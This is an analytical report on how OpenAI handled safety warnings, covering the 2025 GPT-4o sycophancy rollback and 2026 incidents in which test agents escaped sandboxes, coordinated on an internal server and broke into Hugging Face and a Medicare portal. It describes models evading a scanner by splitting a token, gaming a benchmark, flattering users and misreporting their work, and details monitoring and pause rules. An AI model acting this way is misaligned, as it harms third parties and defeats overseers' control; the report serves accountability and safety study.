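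The newspaper's sources also objected to what OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models for some tests, training them further on specialised material to find out how much they could help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Former employees also criticised the company for testing checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and then releasing a later version.

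OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that there was no agreed standard for tests that involve fine-tuning, and that OpenAI said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

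The reply about automation has some merit, because a computer can run thousands of prepared questions overnight, which makes the number of days a poor measure of thoroughness. But automation does not help an expert who is still working out what to ask, and the reply does not address the complaint about fine-tuning, which was that OpenAI had left out a kind of test. When o3 came out, OpenAI wrote that the SAG had reviewed the results and found that the model did not reach the High threshold in any category. Outsiders cannot tell how long the group had for that review.

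OpenAI has since described giving outside testers early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards. This gives testers more time, but they test a model that differs from the one customers will use. Testers can reduce the problem by repeating the most important tests on the final version. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released two weeks after the Financial Times report is a reason to do so, because it combined small changes that had each looked harmless.

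### The evidence before the April 2025 update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of honesty or the user's own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two postmortems on the update, explains how the training encouraged it. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

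The New York Times reconstructed how the model was chosen from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users a new version and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. The version known internally as HH performed best.

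| Evidence OpenAI had | Result for the update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates | Those that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users |
| A/B tests | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day | People often like flattery |
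| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that it was slightly off | No agreed way to weigh an impression |

In the hands-on testing that OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced model designers talk to a new model and judge whether it behaves as the company wants. Accounts differ on how clearly they warned about HH. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some experts were more worried about the change in tone and style. A member of the Model Behavior team, which ran the check, told the Times that HH felt off because it pushed to prolong conversations and praised users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

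If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault and OpenAI's postmortem understates their warning. Both sides have a reason to remember it as they do, since OpenAI can more easily excuse not acting on a vague warning, while having given a precise one reflects better on the testers. The accounts may also be compatible, because people can discuss a problem at length in a chat channel without anyone entering it in the launch review.

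In March, Altman and other leaders also received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into them. The emails concerned earlier versions, so they were not evidence about HH itself, but they gave the company a reason to take the testers' unease seriously.

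### Why OpenAI trusted the numbers

OpenAI writes that it had to choose between the good results and the testers' "subjective flags", and that it launched because of the positive signals from users. It now calls this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the vibe checks.

The favourable results looked stronger than they were because several of them depended on users' approval, which had helped to train the model and then to choose it. A model that had learned to flatter people for a thumbs-up could be expected to do well in a comparison based partly on thumbs-up ratings. The A/B test therefore confirmed that users liked the model, but it could not show whether they liked it for a good reason.

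The share of users who came back each day or week had also become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI says it pays attention to this because people return to something useful. But in autumn 2024 its own researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, but it does mean that frequent use is not reliable evidence of benefit.

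OpenAI could have measured sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the published guidelines for how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as models that mirror the user's feelings or encourage emotional dependence, but had not made this work part of the launch process.

Even a finished test might not have stopped the update. OpenAI had some evaluations of made-up facts and deception, but used them mostly to track progress rather than to block launches. The Preparedness Framework offered no other way to stop the update, because it did not cover a chatbot's manner.

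### The withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. Users soon complained. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

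OpenAI's first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the restored model as "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was itself sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

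The withdrawal therefore removed the worst version but did not solve the problem. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so these cases do not measure the harm it did, but they show why a chatbot's manner can be a safety matter.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

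In its first postmortem, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training, more evaluations and more chances for users to try models before release. In the second, published three days after the rollback was complete, it said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems with made-up facts, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, add a sycophancy evaluation, let volunteers try some models early, and explain even small updates along with their known limitations.

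The sycophancy evaluation appeared within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of the model, gives GPT-5's main chat model a score of 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so some of the improvement could come from training for the test. Better evidence comes from an early comparison on real conversations, in which GPT-5's answers were sycophantic 69 per cent less often for free users and 75 per cent less often for paying ones.

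Other gaps in testing took longer to close. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI said it was still working on ways to measure emotional dependence and mental distress. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported new tests of both. The 15 August version of the default model scored 0.273 out of 1 on the mental health test, and the October update scored 0.926. OpenAI had built the test around situations that its models handled badly, so the low score does not mean that most such conversations went wrong. Still, the company had released another model before it had a test for a serious problem in how the model treated users.

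OpenAI has also disclosed that GPT-5's chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on one category of sexual content. Its researchers read the offending answers and judged them low in severity, and the company launched the model with a promise to improve it. In this case human judgement did outweigh a metric, but OpenAI used it to excuse a bad score.

An update to ChatGPT in August 2026 is a closer parallel to the 2025 decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a test in which simulated users try to draw the model into harmful conversations about self-harm. The previous default model broke OpenAI's rules in 3.3 per cent of replies, and one of the new models did so in 9.9 per cent. An online experiment with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the update and promised to investigate the difference. This decision was better founded than the one in April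 2025, because the online experiment looked for harmful answers and not just popular ones, and OpenAI disclosed the conflicting results. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so a small experiment could easily miss an increase. The system card has no separate section on sycophancy.

OpenAI gave more weight to the evidence that favoured release in April 2025, with GPT-5, and in August 2026. Three cases are too few to establish a bias, and they are not a fair sample. OpenAI publishes system cards for the models it releases, so an update that testers had stopped would probably never appear in one.

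There is clearer evidence that a model's behaviour can now delay its use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new "blocking alignment evaluations", which a model must pass before employees can use it widely. However, OpenAI introduced them after the Hugging Face break-in, and they are meant to catch models that act against instructions or security rules. Testers' impressions alone do not appear to have stopped a ChatGPT update in any publicly known case. There is more public evidence of action on the promise about small updates, as OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for updates made in October 2026.

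Commercial pressure on these decisions has continued. In October 2025 Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

### How much weight to give an impression

Defenders of the April 2025 decision can point out that testers' impressions are noisy. Testers have different tastes and may dislike a model only because it is unfamiliar, so a company that halted a release whenever one of them felt uneasy would hold back many good updates.

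Suppose, as an illustration, that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious behaviour problem. Testers object to 4 of those 5, but also to 19 of the 95 sound updates, or one in five. Only 4 of their 23 objections, about 17 per cent, are then justified. Giving the testers a veto would block 19 sound updates to stop 4 bad ones, while ignoring them would release all 5 bad ones.

Asking for a second opinion helps. If two testers judge each update separately and an update is stopped only if both object, they will catch about 3 of the 5 bad updates and wrongly stop about 4 of the 95 sound ones, so nearly half of the updates they stop will be bad. This works only if they make their mistakes independently, so testers should write down what bothers them, with examples, before they discuss it with each other or see the A/B results.

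A workable rule would be to delay a release briefly, perhaps by five working days, when testers share an objection, and to use that time to look for the suspected fault. The company would first check whether the fault would have lowered each favourable metric. Flattery would not lower a model's maths score and would probably raise its approval among users, so HH's good results were not a reason to dismiss the testers' doubts.

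The team would then test this impression. For HH, it could have written 200 messages containing poor business plans, false beliefs and angry complaints, put them to both GG and HH, and asked people who did not know which model had written each answer to mark the flattering ones. If the share of flattering answers had risen from 10 to 25 per cent, chance would have been a very unlikely explanation. The team would also need to check the answers against the Model Spec, because GG was already sycophantic and comparing HH with GG alone would have made HH look better than it was.

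If the test confirmed the fault, developers would retrain the model. If it found nothing, the update would go ahead when the hold ended. If the result remained unclear, a named executive would decide and record the reasons. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals does not specify how strong a signal has to be or who judges it.

Holding back a change to a chatbot's personality would do little harm, because users would keep the version they already had. Urgent security repairs would need an exemption from the hold, because waiting leaves people exposed. The company should also record how often each kind of objection turns out to be right. After a year or two, it could replace the invented figures above with its own and adjust the length of the hold or the number of testers who must agree.

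## The warnings before the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble in late May, late June and early July. These signs were more definite than the unease some testers had felt about the GPT-4o update a year earlier. Staff had traced one alert to the right test, and a week later they found that someone had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers. The tests resumed after a break of about two days.

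Most of what outsiders know comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The company had the logs and hired outside advisers to check its main findings. But it was describing its own mistakes, and 15 states had already told it to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### From the first note to the break-in

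The agents worked in sandboxes with little or no internet access and fetched the software they needed from a shared internal server. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not find a file left a note on that server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. OpenAI writes that around the same time "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

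On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server. The next day a security tool warned staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

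The agents' heavy use of the server brought it down late on 4 July. After an alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the server with the known weaknesses fixed. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 8 July.

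Over the next two days, agents collected Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run programs on 41 of its servers, take administrator control of some systems and copy four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

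The agents were trying to do well in the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this unsolved group. OpenAI believes the agents were looking for the answers. An outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports.

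Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the break-in as it happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data had been affected. On 19 July another security alert led staff back to ExploitGym, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

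### Why nobody connected the warnings

OpenAI writes that in early July the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But the responders of 27 June had identified the board, and another team had seen an agent using it a month before. This information had not reached the people deciding how to respond to the compromised server.

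Each warning probably also had an ordinary explanation for the people who saw it. Researchers who see an agent misbehave in a training run may treat it as a flaw in the training. Security staff who see scanning during a hacking test may conclude that the test is working, and those who find a hijacked server will look for the vulnerability and fix it. OpenAI partly acknowledges this difficulty, writing that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Someone who had seen all three warnings could have recognised that agents kept finding ways out and were sharing them with one another.

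The repair of 5 and 6 July addressed the server but not the agents' behaviour. It worked against the old route, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. But OpenAI describes no test of whether the agents would look for a new route. The coding agent in the earlier invented example needed a varied retest for the same reason.

The agents that set up a new board on 8 July ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later reviewed that training and found that some agents had received rewards for exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour had become more common during one of the runs. The May observation was therefore potentially the most valuable of the three warnings, because a full investigation might have led OpenAI to close the route before the model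 had learned much from it. Stopping a single test on 27 June would have limited the damage to OpenAI's server, but the same model could have tried again in the next test.

The warnings are much easier to pick out now than they were at the time. OpenAI runs a huge number of agents, and one agent writing notes on a server in May could have been among hundreds of oddities that week. The company has not published how many alerts its on-call staff handled in June or how many were harmless, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decision of 27 June was careless or routine.

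The defence is weaker for 7 July. By then responders knew that someone had gained administrator control of a company server, and they could have learned from the record of the June alert that ExploitGym agents had been misusing it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI does not identify the team that saw the forbidden internet access in May, or say whether the team told anyone. It does not say who received the on-call staff's advice on 27 June. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else made the decision, but OpenAI may have used it loosely for a decision the on-call staff made themselves. OpenAI also has not disclosed who approved the restart on 7 July or whether that person knew about the June alert.

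It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee heard about any of the three warnings before the break-in. Afterwards, OpenAI said in a statement in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. In August, OpenAI wrote that its remedies had been subject to review through its safety governance, and it described the roles of both bodies.

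METR and Redwood Research could not answer these questions because their assessment mainly covered the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation.

Congress has questioned OpenAI about the break-in but has so far received no public answer. On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a letter with 16 detailed questions and a deadline of 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Hawley wrote that OpenAI "knew" about the agents' rogue behaviour and "let the evaluations continue anyway", MeriTalk reports. Hawley told a Senate hearing that Altman had declined an invitation to testify on 30 September, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

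Hawley's accusation is fair when applied to the responders of 27 June, who knew what the agents were doing and advised letting the test continue. It goes too far if it means anyone knowingly let the agents attack Hugging Face, because OpenAI appears to have linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July. The published evidence also does not show that executives knew about the earlier misbehaviour. Even if executives did not know, that would not excuse the company, which is responsible for making sure serious findings reach them.

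The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has also issued a subpoena. By early December, neither Congress nor the state attorneys general appeared to have published findings on who received the warnings. The internal messages and incident tickets from May to July would be the most useful evidence, because they would show what each group wrote before anyone knew the outcome.

### What changed in August, and what OpenAI only planned

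OpenAI's main new safeguard is wider monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. Automated monitors search this reasoning and the model's actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around security. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused this monitoring more on its employees' use of coding agents than on the training runs and tests where the problem developed.

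The technical report mixes rules already in force with plans, sometimes in the same list under the heading "Changes made". Based on the report's wording, the two can be separated as follows, as of 26 August.

| Remedy | Status on 26 August 2026 | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring of frontier models in training and tests | In place; OpenAI was still extending it to all work in which models use tools | Staff had mostly seen network activity, without the reasoning behind it |
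| Notice to security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something | System in place; the 30 minutes are a goal | Findings had no deadline |
| Round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts, with responders able to end the experiment | In place | On 27 June the on-call staff gave advice, and their power to stop the test is unclear |
| Pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | In place, as something OpenAI expects of the teams | Staff could let a test continue without ruling out danger |
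| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page | In development | A stop depends on someone being awake and willing |
| A tool for halting all tests of one kind | In development | Stopping ExploitGym took several steps |
| Severity levels that determine when staff must escalate | In development | Each group judged its own warning |
| Decision rights on pausing, containment, telling affected outsiders and restarting | Planned | OpenAI has named nobody who made these decisions |

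The planned decision rights may matter as much as the monitoring. A rule on who approves a restart would have applied on 7 July, when somebody had to judge whether the repair was enough. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must respond to a misbehaving model, which could bring the researchers who understand the model together with the security staff who had been repairing the server.

### A duty to pause

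The most important rule already in force requires a pause when staff cannot rule out danger. If the monitors page the safety, security and research teams, these teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Responders therefore no longer need proof of danger to stop a test.

The 19 July alert shows roughly how much time this could save. According to OpenAI, a security tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. If staff had been notified within 30 minutes and had paused the tests 30 minutes later, the agents would have stopped by 13:03, before the first of these intrusions appears in the log at 14:43.

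However, the rule might not have worked on 27 June. OpenAI describes it as part of chain-of-thought monitoring, but that day's alert came from a network monitoring tool. The alert was also genuine. Agents were scanning the network, and the responders knew this but still considered it acceptable to continue. Staff who take "false alarm" to mean "nothing dangerous is happening" could reach the same conclusion again during a hacking test, where some hacking is expected. OpenAI could reduce this risk by asking responders to check whether the agent has exceeded what the test permits and, if it has, to pause the test even if they believe they understand why.

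Frequent false alarms would make the rule disruptive. If the monitors paged staff 20 times a week, only one alarm was genuine, and staff cleared 15 of the 19 false ones in time, there would be four unnecessary pauses for every justified one. That would matter little for a test that can run again the next day, but in a large training run the people on call would soon feel pressure to clear alarms quickly. If they started to call alarms false without checking, the rule would no longer be followed in practice. OpenAI could detect this by recording the evidence for each cleared alarm and having someone outside the team check a sample.

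Some evidence suggests that staff feel such pressure. Former employees of AI companies told a British House of Commons committee that commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can discourage people from raising concerns, according to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training and testing. The evidence it heard was about the industry in general, so it cannot explain what happened inside OpenAI on 27 June.

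OpenAI also expects three teams to pause the activity but has not settled who does it, so each team could wait for another. OpenAI could avoid this with a rule that the first person to answer the page must pause the test and that only a named senior colleague may restart it.

### The first doubts about the new system

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that on 20 September, after the new rules were announced, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

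If that is accurate, the run lasted much longer than the new rule should have allowed. The employees may still have followed the rule, since the monitors might not have classed the event among the most severe alerts, or the page might have arrived late. In either case, the system would have detected the event promptly but failed to stop the run soon afterward. No court has yet tested the allegations.

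In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that extra monitoring now allowed staff to stop training if a model used the internet improperly, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This is compatible with California's account, because staff may be able to stop a run and still take two hours to do so.

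Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and the two figures are hard to compare without a common definition of an incident. If both use the same definition, outsiders have seen only a minority of the cases in which the new rules might matter.

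OpenAI writes that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, and it has not published the test behind it. OpenAI had improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so the system could be expected to do well on it. A fairer test would use incidents the monitors' developers had not seen and report how many false alarms the same settings produced.

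The estimate also assumes that paging someone earlier would have led them to stop the test. The alert of 27 June gave OpenAI two weeks' notice, but responders who understood much of what was happening let the test continue. An extra day would help only if the person on call acted differently. Monitoring has one clear advantage over the network alert, because the agents often wrote openly about their intentions in their reasoning. A responder who had read their plans to get round the test might have found it harder to treat the scanning as normal.

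### The delayed notice to Australia

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of at least two that summer. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

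Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from government emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

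Finding the breach took nearly eight weeks, and telling the agency took another four. The first delay is understandable if nobody was monitoring the run, because someone then had to search a very large archive. The second is harder to explain, because the security team knew enough to record the breach by 12 August, and a preliminary warning would not have required a complete investigation. During those four weeks, OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face without mentioning Medicare. The report concerned a different incident, but in it the company promised to decide who tells affected outsiders.

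On 1 September Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and did not mention the break-in at the Australian government's health service, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. The security team had recorded the breach almost three weeks earlier. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told Altman. Either he withheld serious news from a government it directly affected, or nobody had told him before the meeting, which would be a failure of escalation much like the one in July.

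Antena 3 reports that the company's legal and security teams used AI to write parts of the email notice and that employees checked the final text. Lawyers therefore knew about the breach before the notice went out. Their involvement may have delayed it, since lawyers have reason to weigh every sentence that admits a break-in, but no published document shows that it did.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI should have informed those affected much earlier. The company admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The Australian government also had trouble passing on the news. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

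The inquiry's final report recommends clear deadlines for reporting incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). It also recommends barring regulators from using certain compulsory reports as a basis for penalties, though they could still investigate independently. That protection could make a company's lawyers less reluctant to send an early warning. The government had already promised on 10 November to make reporting compulsory within a set time, but had not decided how long companies would have, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

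The starting point of that period will matter as much as its length. If it began when OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach, a three-day limit would have required a notice by 15 August. Starting it only when senior executives learned of the breach would give a company more time to report if its staff were slow to tell them.

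## OpenAI's Astra models, held back after internal tests

In 2026 OpenAI stopped or delayed its work several times because of what staff had found in its models. Under its written policy, the chief executive or a delegate makes decisions about severe risks after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. But none of the four posts OpenAI published about these decisions between 20 July and 1 September mentions the group, the board's committee or any person who decided.

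### A model withdrawn from employees

The earliest case involves a model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Employees were using it on a limited scale, under monitoring, when it began to misbehave in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two incidents.

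In one, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's rules called for posting them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

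In the other incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that graded them. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote openly that it did this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Staff then replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other machines under its user's name and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines,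 with no good reason. This resembles the forbidden log-in in the invented example, so the "low" rating is open to doubt. OpenAI did not give the number of replays, the share of misbehaviour caught or the dates of the pause, though it had restored limited access several weeks before 20 July.

Staff saw a problem, stopped, repaired the model and tested it again, which is how a lab should handle a finding. But although OpenAI knew that a persistent model would search for a way out of its sandbox, it continued its cyber tests without the same monitoring. On the day OpenAI published this account, staff found the credentials that linked those tests to the Hugging Face break-in.

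### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Without waiting for proof of either, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

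In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the early results from Astra. On 1 September, it wrote that the two-week pause came after the break-in and served to harden the training infrastructure.

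OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Many Astra workloads were still stopped in mid-August, and the company moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical. This order did not in itself breach the framework, because the company had treated the model as possibly Critical for three weeks and says it had put new requirements in place. However, OpenAI described them only in general terms and did not say who had judged that the run met them. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

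The evidence for the designation was strong. In an expert-led assessment, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. In another test, based on 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, it found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI nevertheless decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release in September. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. The company also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The findings therefore delayed the release and restricted what most customers could do with the model.

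Outside test results give reason to question the safeguards. OpenAI had surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with tempting targets, to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the task. With production safeguards off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach these targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports this result and notes that the attacks were simulated. Both results can be right, because OpenAI modelled its test on the Hugging Face incident, and a model that behaves well in that situation may still misbehave when tempted differently.

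### Eleven days without frontier training

OpenAI's account of the 20 September escape, summarised by Mint, largely confirms the delay alleged in California's lawsuit. After an internal research model reached a public chatbot during training, the monitoring system took 15 minutes to raise an alert, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and any other use of them that involved tools.

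OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October.

*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments during the pause. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and barred internet access during training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors.

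This was a better basis for a restart than OpenAI is known to have had in July, but there is still little outside confirmation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. It is not publicly known who approved the restart.

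### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes the article at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, because it did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

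*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain described safety and alignment as involving a "trade-off". Mint reports that the new model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning it was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. The long-horizon model had escaped its sandbox through the same kind of persistence, so one change in training may have caused both the improvement and the fault. OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle this.

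Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work. OpenAI has not disclosed what the bar was, who set it or how far the model fell short. It is also not known whether Jain made the decision to hold the model back or recommended it to someone else. The interview shows that the head of safety knew the results and could discuss them in public, but not that Jain could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted it.

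Altman told CNBC that the decision to hold the model back was "normal course", because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that had reached the chatbot. OpenAI hopes to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and build later versions from it, so it has not written off most of its investment.

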